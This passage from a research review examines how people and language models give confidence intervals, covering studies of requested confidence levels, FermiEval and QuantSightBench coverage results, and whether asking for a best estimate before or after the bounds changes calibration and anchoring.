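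In FermiEval and QuantSightBench, the two main benchmarks of directly stated intervals, models give both bounds in the same answer. The benchmarks therefore cannot show whether separate questions about the lower and upper bounds would help models as they help people. This would be easy to test, either with two questions in one prompt or with two separate calls.

### People mostly ignore the level

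In five experiments, Teigen and Jørgensen found that people gave intervals of about the same width whatever level of confidence the instructions requested, in numbers or in words. The 90% intervals were therefore far too narrow, while the 50% intervals were less overconfident. Participants did much better when they could choose a range without an assigned confidence level.

The participants estimated quantities such as the population of Spain, an example given in *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates*. After giving 90% intervals, they put the chance that these contained the true value at about 50%, and the actual share was even lower. Their intervals were neither calibrated nor faithful, so they failed both tests that apply to every protocol. A follow-up question can reveal that someone who gives a narrow 90% interval is quite unsure of it.

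For *The Ignorance of Confidence Levels in Minimum-Maximum Software Development Effort Intervals*, Jørgensen hired 62 software developers to estimate how many hours they would need to build a program that recommends jogging shoes. He randomly assigned them to give either a 98% or an 80% interval. The instructions explained the confidence level as a frequency, such as 98 out of 100 similar situations.

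| Level requested | Median minimum | Median maximum | Median width, relative to the most likely effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 112 hours | 176 hours | 0.40 |
| 98% | 110 hours | 210 hours | 0.44 |

The difference in relative width was not statistically significant. Jørgensen calculated from the errors in two sets of earlier software estimates that the 98% intervals should have been about 2.5 times as wide as the 80% intervals. The study was too small to rule out a modest effect of the confidence level, but it could easily have detected a 2.5-fold difference. He concluded that "overconfidence" may be the wrong name for the problem, because the developers seemed to ignore the confidence level.

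Intervals that barely change with the requested confidence level imply strange beliefs if taken literally. Suppose someone gives 80 to 120 as a 75% interval for the silver deficit and 79 to 121 as a 99% interval. She would be assigning 24% of the probability to two narrow ranges, 79 to 80 and 120 to 121. At least one of the intervals probably does not express her belief.

*Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* describes a 2007 study by Budescu and Du in which people's 90% intervals were too narrow, their 70% intervals were about right and their 50% intervals were too wide. People are therefore not overconfident at every level. However, someone who gave a range with a 70% chance of being right, whatever level was requested, would produce the same pattern, so the result is compatible with people adjusting their ranges only slightly to the level.

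Each of Jørgensen's developers saw only one level. In O'Hagan's taxi exercise, people likewise distinguished between the two upper limits only when they had to give both. People may need to see two levels together before the difference affects their answers. A model that receives one level per call cannot make that comparison.

### FermiEval

Epstein and colleagues built the FermiEval benchmark from Fermi questions used in Science Olympiad contests. These questions call for a rough estimate from general knowledge, such as the number of pennies needed to cover Pennsylvania, for which the reference answer is 10¹³. Every answer is a power of ten, and the model has to give its bounds as whole-number exponents. The benchmark has 500 questions for adjusting methods and another 500 for testing them.

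The models had to give an interval at a confidence level of 90%, 95%, 99% or 99.8%. They could reason briefly, but the whole response was limited to 256 tokens. The main models were GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a small Grok model, all now old.

On average, the 99% intervals contained the true answer only about 65% of the time, and coverage stayed roughly constant as the requested level rose. A model that underestimated its errors by a fixed factor could also have poor coverage at a single level, but its coverage would rise with the requested level because its intervals would widen. The last column of the table shows the coverage this would produce for GPT-4o-mini, assuming that its errors follow a normal curve on the scale of exponents and that the factor is chosen to match the 90% figure.

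| Level requested | GPT-4o-mini's coverage | Expected coverage if its intervals were too narrow by a fixed factor |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 63% |
| 95% | 59% | 71% |
| 99% | 64% | 84% |

With 500 questions, each measured figure has a standard error of about two percentage points, so chance could explain the dip at 95% but hardly the 20-point shortfall at 99%. However, the expected rise would be smaller if the model's errors have heavier tails than a normal curve.

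The interval scores also suggest that the models barely adjusted their intervals to the confidence level requested. The multiplier on misses is 20 at 90% and 200 at 99%, so a model that gave identical intervals at both levels would see its score rise almost tenfold. Claude 3.5 Haiku's score rose just over tenfold, from 31 to 322, so asking for more confidence apparently did not reduce its average miss. GPT-4o-mini's score rose 8.5-fold, from 28 to 238, which suggests at most a small improvement.

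The same scores imply that the misses were large. GPT-4o-mini's 90% intervals missed 37% of the answers, and a score of 28 means that those misses averaged between three and four powers of ten, unless the intervals were very wide. A few extreme errors may account for much of that average, because the benchmark accepts answers from 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to 10¹⁰⁰. But a model that is wrong by a factor of a thousand would need a far wider interval to include the true answer, so coverage could stay nearly flat even if the model widened its intervals a little.

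Rounding the bounds to whole-number exponents can hide small changes in width. Someone with the lognormal belief about silver would be over 99% sure that the nearest power of ten is 10². Their best answer would then be an interval from 10² to 10² at 90%, 95% and 99% alike, and the prompt tells the model to answer this way. But an interval that stays the same for this reason should still contain the true value at least as often as requested, so rounding cannot explain why 99% intervals contain it 65% of the time.

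### QuantSightBench

Qin and Andriushchenko tested 11 larger and newer models on 1,000 forecasting questions with finer numerical answers, which became public between September 2025 and January 2026. In the main test, each model could search about 320,000 news articles from January to August 2025 before giving a 90% interval.

Every model's coverage was clearly below 90%. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest at 79.1%, followed by Grok 4 at 76.4% and GPT-5.4 at 75.3%. DeepSeek v3.2 had the lowest at 61.5%. The standard error is about 1.4 points, so the ranking of models with similar coverage means little.

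Wide intervals can still have low coverage. Claude Sonnet 4.5's intervals were fairly wide but contained only 68.0% of the true values, so many were in the wrong place. GPT-5.1's coverage, 74.6%, was slightly lower than GPT-5.4's, but its interval score was better.

These models did respond to the confidence level. Naming 90% in the prompt raised Claude Opus 4.6's coverage from 67.0% to 73.6%, close to the seven-point gain for GPT-5.4. Lower coverage without a stated level is not a calibration failure, because the prompt didn't ask for 90%. It does show roughly what level the models' ranges represent by default, and naming 90% closed less than a third of the gap between that level and 90%.

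Models also give such ranges without being asked for them. When the researchers asked GPT-5.1 for the population of Montreal in 2027, it forecast 4.76 million for the metropolitan area, with a "plausible range" of 4.52 to 4.96 million. It gave no probability for the range.

In a separate comparison, the researchers gave GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro background information and asked for 80%, 90% or 95% intervals. All three models gave wider intervals at higher confidence levels, but the gap between requested and actual coverage also grew. This failure is milder than FermiEval's. The newer models may be better at this, but the two benchmarks also use different questions, answer formats and confidence levels. QuantSightBench did not test 99%, the level at which FermiEval's intervals did worst.

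The interval scores for Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1 were better at higher confidence levels, even though the interval score normally penalizes misses more heavily there. The intervals these models labeled 95% would therefore have made better 90% intervals than the ones they gave for 90%. An engineer could ask for a higher level than needed, but how much higher would depend on the model and the questions, and Gemini 3 Pro's scores got worse as the level rose.

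### Large numbers, hard questions and reasoning

Coverage in QuantSightBench falls as the true values get larger. Most models covered more than 80% of values between 1 and 10. For values above 100,000, most covered fewer than 65% and several covered fewer than 50%. Qin and Andriushchenko conclude that models have trouble judging the scale of large quantities.

Part of this decline could result from sorting questions by their outcomes. Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives the interval 20,000 to 90,000 for many quantities. Any that turns out above 100,000 is a miss and goes into the group of large values, so that group contains more of the quantities that turned out unexpectedly high. Sorting by the model's median forecast would avoid this problem and give a fairer test of whether scale itself makes forecasting harder.

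The width of the models' intervals partly reflects how hard a question is. Every model tended to give wider intervals, relative to the true value, when the midpoint of its interval was further off. But the intervals did not widen enough, and coverage fell from about 86% on questions where the model made one round of searches to 65% on those with five. The researchers attribute the drop to harder questions rather than to the searching itself, since models search more when an answer is hard to find.

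Claude Opus 4.5 gained the most from higher reasoning effort. Claude Sonnet 4.5's coverage also rose, from 69.9% to 72.7%, and Gemini 3 Pro's rose from 63.1% to 65.0%. GPT-5.1's coverage stayed between 76.0% and 78.4%, so its apparent peak at medium effort may be due to chance. The best combination of model and effort in this comparison was more than 11 points short of 90% coverage.

QuantSightBench tests more than the effect of asking for two bounds. Its prompt places the median between the lower and upper bounds, so the median could act as an anchor for the upper bound. The prompt also includes an instruction to use wide intervals if the model finds no relevant articles. Because every model received the same prompt, the results cannot show how much either feature matters.

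### Newer models

GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are no longer the leading models. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) tested later ones, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on data analysis. Each task gives the model an invented story, a table of synthetic data and tools for running code. One story is about how irrigation affects soil erosion. The researchers generated the data, so they know the true answers, and a model cannot have memorized them.

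Every model's 95% intervals contained the true value less than 95% of the time, so recent models still give overconfident intervals, at least on this kind of task. But a model with data and code can calculate an interval with standard statistical methods, so a miss may come from a poor analysis rather than a poor sense of its own uncertainty. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well these models would do on Fermi questions.

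GPT-6 Astra had the best overall score and answered 96% of the yes-or-no and similar tasks correctly. But it scored 0.507 on the measure that combines numerical errors with interval scores, where lower is better, while the open-weight model GLM 5.3 scored 0.454. This ranking is not reliable, because there were only 39 numerical tasks and results differed greatly between runs, but it suggests that a model's overall rank is a poor guide to the quality of its intervals.

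### Why 90% and 99% might get similar answers

Jørgensen thinks that the developers ignored the level because they had no way to tell whether something was 98% or 80% likely. A model that writes two plausible-looking bounds without calculating a spread could ignore the level for the same reason. For the silver belief, going from 90% to 99% means multiplying the log-scale spread by 2.576 instead of 1.645, which changes the interval from 50–200 to about 34–296. A model can easily do that arithmetic, but the prompt contains no instruction to do it.

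*The case for overconfidence is overstated* offers a different explanation. In ordinary conversation, people want a guess to be informative as well as accurate. "Between 1 million and 1 billion" is a safe but useless answer to a question about the population of the UK. People therefore tend to give a range narrow enough to be useful, whatever confidence level the researcher asks for. When people are asked instead how confident they are that the population exceeds 60 million, "95%" is no more informative than "50%", so they have no reason to sound more precise than they are. This would explain why people are more overconfident when they give intervals than when they give probabilities.

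One reader objected that an everyday habit does not excuse someone who has been explicitly asked for a 90% interval. The reply in the essay's defense was that most studies do not reward participants for giving the intervals they really believe. Paying people for getting nine of ten intervals correct would not work, because they could give nine absurdly wide intervals and one absurdly narrow one, but the interval score solves this problem when the level is fixed. An experiment that paid people by that score, and explained it clearly, could test whether they still ignore the level when precision costs them money.

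Models may have learned the same habit from human writing, where people usually mean their ranges to be useful. When the prompt named no confidence level, the ranges from GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 covered only about two-thirds of the true values, which fits this explanation. But people and models could behave similarly for different reasons. Epstein and colleagues instead propose that a model has access to only a truncated part of its own belief each time it answers, which would also keep coverage from rising.

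Coverage alone cannot distinguish between these explanations. A more direct test would be to pose the same questions to a model at confidence levels of 50%, 80%, 90% and 99%, each in a fresh call, and compare the widths of the intervals. If the widths barely changed, the requested level would have little effect on the model's answers. If they grew as much as they should but coverage stayed low, the likelier problem would be large errors that the intervals don't account for.

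Teigen and Jørgensen's follow-up question would also work with models. The experimenter could show a model one of its own 90% intervals in a new conversation, without the 90% label, and ask how likely it is to contain the true value. An answer near 60% would mean the original interval was unfaithful to the model's own confidence, as well as too narrow. An answer near 90% would suggest the model is that confident, in which case rewording the request for bounds would probably do little to fix its calibration.

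## Asking people for a best estimate before or after the bounds

SHELF and IDEA ask for the bounds before the best estimate, partly to keep the estimate from pulling the bounds inward. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman described this effect in *Judgment under Uncertainty* in 1974, and much of the later work on question order tests their argument.

### Starting from the middle

In their best-known demonstration, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune to get a number between 0 and 100. They asked people whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than that number, and then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25% in the group that saw 10 and 45% in the group that saw 65.

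They thought people also anchor on numbers they come up with themselves. Suppose someone has to name a value that the Dow Jones stock index has only a 10% chance of exceeding. She will naturally think of her best estimate and move up from it until the number seems high enough. If she stops too soon, her upper value will be too low. Her lower value will be too high for the same reason, and the interval between them will be too narrow.

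Welsh and Begg (2018), in *More-or-less elicitation (MOLE)*, give a reason why people who work outward from a best estimate stop too soon. They are unsure where a bound should go, so they find a range of values acceptable and stop at the first one they reach. For the lognormal belief about silver, a person who starts at the median of 100 and goes only 60% of the way to the bounds of 50 and 200, on a log scale, will report 66 to 152, which contains 68% of the probability.

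Tversky and Kahneman tested the idea with 24 quantities, such as the air distance from New Delhi to Peking. One group gave values that they thought the truth had a 10% chance of falling beyond. It fell beyond them 24% of the time, so 80% intervals made from these values would contain the truth only about 52% of the time. A second group saw the first group's median answers and gave the odds against the truth falling beyond each one. Odds of 9 to 1 would have matched the first group's judgments, but the median was 3 to 1, and the second group was somewhat underconfident.

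The result shows that the form of the question affects the tails, but not that a best estimate narrows them, because the second group answered fixed-value questions and neither group had to state a best estimate. The argument's prediction about order also depends on what people do silently. If everyone already starts from an unspoken best estimate, asking for it first should change nothing, but if stating it strengthens the anchor, the bounds should move closer together. Wider intervals would count against both versions of the argument.

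### Adding a best estimate to the questions

*Managing Overconfidence* (Russo and Schoemaker, MIT Sloan Management Review, 1992) opens with an example of a range that was too narrow. A manufacturer's marketing staff projected sales of 23 to 35 units a day, and the company designed a highly automated factory for that range. A recession pushed sales well below 23, and the plant made enormous losses. According to *More-Or-Less Elicitation (MOLE)* (Welsh, Lee and Begg, 2008), Russo and Schoemaker also tested the anchoring argument and found the predicted effect. Later papers that cite this result give its direction but not its size.

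Block and Harper (1991), in *Overconfidence in Estimation*, found the opposite. In five experiments with 512 participants in all, they compared people who gave only a range with people who had to write down a best estimate first. Each participant gave either 50% or 90% ranges for 10 or 12 quantities, such as the area of Singapore. Some participants saw another person's best estimate instead of writing their own, and were free to ignore it. The table shows coverage for unfamiliar quantities.

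| Experiment | Level requested | Range only | Own estimate written first | Another person's estimate shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 34.6% | 46.1% | – |
| 3 | 50% | – | 41.7% | 26.8% |
| 4 | 50% | 35.0% | 46.7% | 32.9% |
| 5 | 90% | 34.5% | 43.8% | – |
| 6 | 90% | 34.8% | 45.2% | 30.8% |
| 6, after rating their own ability | 90% | 34.4% | 39.6% | 35.2% |

Writing down an estimate raised coverage by 5 to 12 percentage points. In Experiment 5, the upper bound was typically 3.9 times the lower bound without a written estimate and 5.6 times with one. Around a silver estimate of 100, those ratios give ranges of 51–197 and 42–237. People who wrote an estimate were still very overconfident at the 90% level. Their 90% ranges did no better than other people's 50% ranges, which is another sign that people mostly ignore the confidence level.

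In Experiment 5, Block and Harper told another group to think of a best guess but not write it down. Coverage was 35.0%, almost the same as for people who gave only a range. This fits the idea that people start from a silent estimate anyway, and that something about writing it down makes them widen the range.

Seeing someone else's number did anchor people's ranges. The midpoints of their ranges had a correlation of about 0.4 to 0.5 with the number they saw. But seeing the number had no consistent effect on the width of the ranges, and these people were no more overconfident than those who saw no number.

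These experiments compared people who gave a best estimate before a range with people who gave only a range, so they don't show whether asking for the estimate after the range would have helped as much. Welsh, Lee and Begg also point out that Block and Harper used paper booklets, so a participant could have filled in the range first and then gone back to write an estimate inside it.

Welsh, Lee and Begg therefore used software that locked each question until the participant had answered the one before. They analyzed data from 36 students who estimated how many circles were on a screen. In one condition the students gave a minimum and a maximum, and in another they gave a best guess first. Coverage was 27.1% without the guess and 23.8% with it, and the ranges averaged 100 circles wide without it and 85 with it. Both differences were in the direction Tversky and Kahneman predicted, but neither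 was statistically significant.

The task was also a poor test of knowledge. The true number varied from 100 to 300, but the students' estimates barely correlated with it in either condition. As in Block and Harper's experiments, one condition did not ask for a best estimate, so the experiment again tested the effect of adding a question.

The same experiment tested a method that works inward from the extremes. The software started with a range of 0 to 400, repeatedly asked which of two numbers was closer to the truth, and discarded the values that the student's answers ruled out with certainty. The remaining ranges contained the truth 91% of the time. However, in Welsh and Begg's later reanalysis, these ranges averaged 264 circles wide, while the true numbers spanned only 200, so high coverage was easy to get. The method also gave students much longer to look at the circles. It may well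 reduce overconfidence, but the experiment provides little evidence on whether asking directly for bounds has the same effect, because a person asked for the lowest plausible value can still start with a best guess and work down.

### How a best estimate could widen a range

Block and Harper's explanation is that people discover how little they know when they have to commit to a number. In Experiment 6, some participants rated their ability to estimate each quantity on a scale from 1 to 10. The average was 4.3 for people who gave only a range. It was lower, at 3.5, for people who had just written their own estimate, and higher, at 5.1, for people who had just seen someone else's. These ratings are consistent with the explanation, but they don't prove that lower confidence caused the wider ranges.

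Round numbers could also widen a range. Suppose someone who uses multiples of 50 would have given a range of 100 to 150 for the silver deficit. If she has already written 100 as her best estimate, she needs a lower bound below it, and the next multiple down is 50. Her range becomes 50 to 150, although she is no less sure. In *Does anchoring cause overconfidence only in experts?*, Bruza, Welsh and colleagues (2011) proposed this explanation and predicted that it would apply less to experts, who tend to give more exact numbers. Experts might then show the narrowing that Tversky and Kahneman expected.

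In Adelaide, 307 psychology students answered 20 questions about Australian football and 20 about general knowledge. One group gave 80% ranges, and the other gave a best guess before the range. The table shows the average width of the ranges as a share of the true value, after trimming extreme answers.

| Questions and self-rated knowledge | Range only | Best guess first | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
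| Football, low | 0.110 | 0.176 | 60% |
| Football, high | 0.041 | 0.074 | 80% |
| General knowledge, low | 0.157 | 0.265 | 69% |
| General knowledge, high | 0.109 | 0.150 | 38% |

Ranges were wider after a best guess in all four groups, including the more knowledgeable ones. Bruza and colleagues concluded that the guess had a larger effect on people with little knowledge. The evidence for this is weak. They found no such difference with a standard test and relied on one they designed for the purpose. The conclusion also depends on measuring the increase in absolute terms. Relative to their original ranges, people who knew more about football widened theirs more than people who knew less.

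The football answers contained few round numbers, averaging well under one final zero per estimate. The ranges still widened a great deal, so rounding is unlikely to be the whole explanation. However, Welsh, Navarro and Begg (2011), in *Number Preference, Precision and Implicit Confidence*, found that the number of significant figures in an estimate helps to predict how confident the person is, and that this could account for a 9% difference in calibration. People who answer "100" and "103" are therefore probably expressing different levels of confidence.

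Another possible explanation comes from the idea that people keep their ranges narrow to be informative. Once they have given the questioner a precise best estimate, they can follow it with a vaguer range and still be informative. None of these experiments tested this explanation.

### Letting experts choose the level

Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts*, introduced the four-step questions that IDEA often uses, in which the expert gives an interval and lastly states their confidence in it. They compared this with a three-point procedure, in which the expert gives only the limits and a best guess, and the investigator sets the interval's confidence level, such as 80%.

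They ran three studies with 21, 24 and 34 experts. The experts in the first two, mainly epidemiologists, predicted rates of infectious disease, and the ecologists and biologists in the third predicted populations of marine invertebrates. Across the three studies, 80% intervals contained the truth 68.1% of the time, an overconfidence of 11.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 20.3). The gap was much larger in most earlier work.

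Both procedures ask for the limits before the best guess, so the studies don't test whether the order of the questions matters. The comparison with earlier work can't isolate the effect of order either, because the people and the questions also differed.

The studies do compare procedures that differ in who sets the level. In the second and third studies, the four-step procedure reduced overconfidence more than the three-point procedure, by 0.61 standard deviations (Cohen's d). The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.04 to 1.18, so the true benefit could be large or close to nothing. A benefit is plausible because people take little notice of a level that someone else has set. An expert who can choose the level only has to judge the interval she has already given.

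### The same questions in two orders

*Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (2020), by the psychologist David Mandel and colleagues, contains the best test of order. For each quantity, every participant gave the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, their confidence that the interval contained the true value, and their best estimate. The only difference was whether they gave the best estimate first or last.

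Adults in Canada and the United States took part online, and each estimated 18 percentages. A third of the questions were about facts, such as the share of an adult's bones that are in the head. Participants could look those up despite instructions not to, so the rest were about other people in the survey, such as what share had petted a cat in the last three days or what share knew that Volvo is a Swedish car manufacturer.

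To compare intervals that had different levels of confidence, Mandel and colleagues rescaled them all to 80%. For a best estimate B, bounds L and U, and stated confidence C, the new bounds are

lower bound = B − (B − L) × 80%/C,

upper bound = B + (U − B) × 80%/C.

Someone who gives 60 to 150 for the silver deficit, with a best estimate of 100 and 75% confidence, would get a rescaled interval of about 57 to 153. The rescaling is approximate. If a person's belief follows a normal curve, an interval containing 75% of the probability will contain 78% after rescaling. This error explains only about two points of the overconfidence in the results, since most participants' average confidence was close to 75%.

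| Experiment | Best estimate | Average error of the best estimate | Interval width | Stated confidence | Coverage at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a (179 people) | First | 22.1 | 42.0 | 74.4% | 62.4% |
| | Last | 20.5 | 42.7 | 72.8% | 67.6% |
| 1b (217 people) | First | 21.6 | 43.6 | 75.8% | 67.5% |
| | Last | 19.7 | 41.4 | 75.1% | 67.1% |
| 2 (154 people) | First | 21.5 | 38.6 | 73.5% | 60.5% |
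| | Last | 20.1 | 41.9 | 72.8% | 64.3% |

The order had no significant effect on interval width, confidence or coverage. Intervals were slightly narrower when people gave the best estimate first in two experiments, and slightly wider in the third. This is evidence against both a strong anchoring effect and the idea that giving the best estimate first makes people more cautious.

The average of the three differences in coverage, weighted by the number of people, is 2.6 percentage points in favor of putting the best estimate last. The margin of error is a little under four points either way, so the true advantage could be as high as six points or slightly negative. The participants' coverage fell about 15 points short of 80%, so even a six-point gain would leave most of their overconfidence.

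Mandel and colleagues stress that the order had no significant effect on the accuracy of the best estimates themselves in eight of nine separate tests, one for each type of question in each experiment. But in all nine, the average error was smaller when the best estimate came last. When they pooled the data, the effect size was 0.285, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.117 to 0.453. They warn about the risks of pooling one's own experiments, and the nine tests are not independent because the same people answered all three types of question. Still, the results fit a small benefit better than none, with errors of about 21 percentage points falling by between 1.5 and 1.9 points.

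The usual explanation for such a benefit is that considering the extremes first brings more evidence to mind. If so, people who gave good intervals should also have given good best estimates, and this link should have been stronger when the intervals came first. But the correlation between coverage and error did not differ significantly between the two orders (−0.34 with the intervals first and −0.40 with the best estimate first). Another possibility is that the two bounds move wild guesses toward the middle of the scale, which tends to help when people know little about a percentage.

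A set of answers was coherent if the best estimate lay between the bounds or on one of them. About 75% of the sets in Experiments 1a and 1b were complete and coherent. In Experiment 2, Mandel and colleagues put the task at the start of the survey and reminded people that the lowest value should be below the best one, and the figure rose to 89%. They report these figures by experiment, not by order, so the effect of order on coherence is unknown.

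The researchers excluded 304 of the 854 participants who had passed the other checks because they gave too few coherent answers. Those excluded had lower scores on a test of reasoning. If one order confuses people more, excluding the confused ones could hide some of that order's harmful effect or make the remaining group look better. The final groups contained 291 people with the best estimate first and 259 with it last, a difference that chance could easily produce.

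An experiment like this can control the order in which an investigator asks the questions, which is what a protocol can specify, but not the order in which people think about them. The instructions listed all four questions in advance, and every participant went through them 18 times. A participant in the best-last group could have settled on a best estimate before touching the slider for the lowest value, just as a model can settle on a median in its hidden reasoning.

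### How strong the case for bounds first is

Studies of people give only weak support for asking for the bounds first to improve the width or coverage of intervals. In another of their 2004 experiments, Soll and Klayman asked for the median before, between or after the bounds, and its position made no difference to coverage. This agrees with Mandel and colleagues' results. Soll and Klayman set the confidence level themselves, whereas Mandel and colleagues let participants state their own, so the lack of an effect does not seem to depend on who chooses the level.

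There is better evidence for asking for a best estimate at all. Bruza and colleagues list Soll and Klayman's work among several studies in which asking for one led to wider ranges, as it did for Block and Harper. The two findings are compatible if the extra question helps whether it comes before or after the bounds. Letting people state their own confidence also has some support. Mandel and colleagues' amateurs did this in both orders, and their coverage of 60% to 68% was not far below the 68.1% of Speirs-Bridge and colleagues' experts. The questions differed too much to compare the results closely, but the amateurs who gave their best estimate first did not do noticeably badly.

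Asking for the bounds first makes the best estimate slightly more accurate. An investigator who needs all the numbers anyway can get this improvement without asking anything extra. One who needs only a best estimate would have to ask three more questions, and Mandel and colleagues point out that other methods improve accuracy more for a similar effort. In an earlier study of probability judgments, Mandel's group asked for four related probabilities and adjusted them to be consistent with one another, which improved accuracy with an effect size of 0.96.

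Experts might respond to order differently from Mandel and colleagues' participants, who were members of the public and were paid the same regardless of accuracy. SHELF also requires a facilitator to challenge the expert's bounds before the expert gives a best estimate, and these participants had no facilitator. The experiments therefore test SHELF's order of questions without the step that may do most to widen the range.

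## Asking a model for a best estimate first

A model asked for its best estimate first might answer the silver question with "Best estimate: 100. 90% range: 70 to 140." It draws the lower bound l from P(l given the question and m), where m is the 100 it just wrote. If asked for the bounds first, it draws l from P(l given the question).

The bounds should depend somewhat on the median, since a median of 100 would be inconsistent with a range of 400 to 900. Writing the median first does harm only if it makes the range too narrow or less accurately placed.

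### How a written median could lower coverage

A simple form of Tversky and Kahneman's argument about people applies to models. The model starts from the number it has written and doesn't move far enough from it. In the silver example, a model that goes only 60% of the way to the correct bounds on a log scale reports a range from 66 to 152, which contains about 68% of the belief instead of 90%. More generally, a model that goes a share s of the way reports a range from 100 / 2^s to 100 × 2^s.

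| Share of the correct distance | Reported 90% range | Share of the belief inside |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50 to 200 | 90% |
| 80% | 57 to 174 | 81% |
| 60% | 66 to 152 | 68% |
| 40% | 76 to 132 | 49% |
| 20% | 87 to 115 | 26% |

Coverage can also fall when the range has the right width, because a model samples its first estimate and might write 100 on one run and 140 on the next. Halving and doubling 140 gives a range of 70 to 280, which contains 79% of the belief. If first estimates scatter half as widely as the belief (again on a log scale), ranges of the right width will contain the truth about 86% of the time. If they scatter just as widely, the figure is 76%. Asking for the estimate in several separate calls and building the range around their median would reduce this loss, but it would not widen a range that is too narrow.

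A third possibility is that models copy conventional margins. People often write an estimate followed by "plus or minus 10%" or 20%, regardless of how much they know about the subject. A model that wrote 100 and then added a 20% margin would give 80 to 120, which contains 37% of the belief's probability.

A written median could also have no effect, or widen the range, as it did in several of the experiments on people. The argument alone can't show which of these happens in models.

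### Value, lower bound, upper bound

Hobor and colleagues asked eleven models for a best estimate followed by the lower and upper bounds of a 95% interval ("value, lower, upper"). They took 100 questions from each of four sources: personality tests, a US health survey, health statistics by country, and the job site Glassdoor. One question was what percentage of people from Germany are extremely high in conscientiousness. The researchers calculated the answers from raw data so that a model could not recall a published figure.

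Coverage ranged from 9% to 44% and depended heavily on the model. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 42.6%, GPT-5.2 20.0% and Claude Haiku 4.5 9.5%. If self-anchoring were the whole explanation and the models' underlying beliefs were calibrated, Opus would have moved about 29% of the correct distance from its estimate and Haiku about 6%.

A simpler explanation for much of this shortfall is that the models' estimates were far from the truth. Haiku's typical estimate was off by about 90% of the true value, so where the truth was 40%, it might have answered 4% or 76%. A range around such an estimate will usually miss the true value unless it is very wide. Opus's typical error was about 23%. On the health survey, the models' median answer was 18.0%, while the true median was 40.3%. Hobor and colleagues call this an anchoring bias toward low values, but they did not vary any number that the models saw, so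 the models may simply tend to guess low.

The wording may have narrowed the intervals too. The German question asks for "a 95% confidence interval" around a percentage. Statisticians often use that phrase for a survey's sampling error, which is about 2.5 percentage points either way for a result of 20% among 1,000 people. A model that read the question this way would give a very narrow range even if its estimate was less certain than the range suggests.

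The prompt used by Qin and Andriushchenko asks for the lower bound first, and the 90% intervals they got from Opus 4.5 contained the true value 65% to 73% of the time. That gap of more than 20 points is almost no evidence about the effect of order, because the questions and nominal levels also differ and Qin and Andriushchenko's models had background information. Missing answers further complicate the comparison, because the models' coverage figures don't all refer to the same questions. In Hobor and colleagues' tests, Haiku gave no usable answer to a quarter of the questions, often because it asked for clarification, and DeepSeek-Reasoner failed on 89% at low effort because it used up its token budget on reasoning.

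### Numbers from outside

Much more research has tested whether models follow numbers that someone else puts in the prompt. Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, tested 11 models on 100 questions. For 60 of the questions, the model first said whether the answer was higher or lower than a given number, for example whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords, and then gave its own estimate. For the other 40, the prompt mentioned an irrelevant number, such as 114 on a slot machine, before asking for a quantity such as the weight of a pelican.

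They measured the effect of the higher-or-lower questions with an anchoring index:

index = (median answer after the high anchor − median answer after the low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor).

If anchors of 50 and 200 produced median silver estimates of 80 and 140, the index would be 60/150, or 0.4. An index of 0 means the anchors had no effect, and 1 means the estimates differed by as much as the anchors did. Human studies usually find 0.4 to 0.6. Huang and colleagues counted a question as anchored if its index was above 0.4 and the difference was statistically significant. For the irrelevant numbers, they required a significant change averaging more than 20%.

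By these standards, between 22% and 61% of questions showed anchoring, depending on the model. Reasoning models did best, with 22% for Qwen3-235B and 25% for DeepSeek-R1, compared with 27% for GPT-4o and 37% for GPT-4o-mini. All of these models are now old. Irrelevant numbers had much less effect on the better models. For example, Qwen3-235B was anchored on 5% of the slot-machine questions but on 33% of the higher-or-lower ones.

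Part of that difference may come from the model's earlier answer. In the higher-or-lower test, the model has already replied "Lower" when it gives its estimate, so a number above 2,500 would contradict that reply. The test therefore combines the effect of seeing the anchor with the effect of having answered a question about it. An experimenter could separate the two by showing the anchor without asking for a comparison.

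Knowing the answer protects a model from anchors. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b had a median anchoring index of 0 on general-knowledge questions and 0.90 to 1.01 on questions about invented quantities. Using the anchor may be reasonable for an invented quantity, because the model has no other information. Unlike people, the model did not combine partial knowledge with partial reliance on the anchor. Most quantities worth asking about are ones for which knowledge is partial.

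Jhang tested newer models with irrelevant anchors set at two-thirds and 1.5 times the true value. The estimates from GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 hardly moved, while the much smaller Qwen3-8B had an anchoring index of 0.95. But a preliminary screening had found that Sol could already answer too many of the questions, so its result is weak evidence of how it responds to anchors on questions it cannot answer.

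Two other studies looked at how an anchor affects a model's calculations. *Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) computed the probability that six small, old models gave to every answer from 0% to 100%, rather than sampling answers. It used questions like Tversky and Kahneman's about African countries in the United Nations. Higher anchors mostly raised the average answer, by amounts that varied a lot between models. The same method could show whether an anchor narrows the whole distribution, which matters more for intervals.

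Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, traced anchoring through the connections inside four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They turned 100 estimation questions into multiple-choice questions with nine options and put a sentence about a slot machine that included a number before each one. In a control version, a string of X's replaced the number. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, low anchors moved the average answer down by 14% of the range of options and high anchors moved it up by 20%. In the equivalent Llama model, the shifts were 6% and 2%. Within each model, low and high anchors affected the answer through largely the same connections. It is unknown whether a number the model has written itself also affects the answer through these connections, but the same method could test this.

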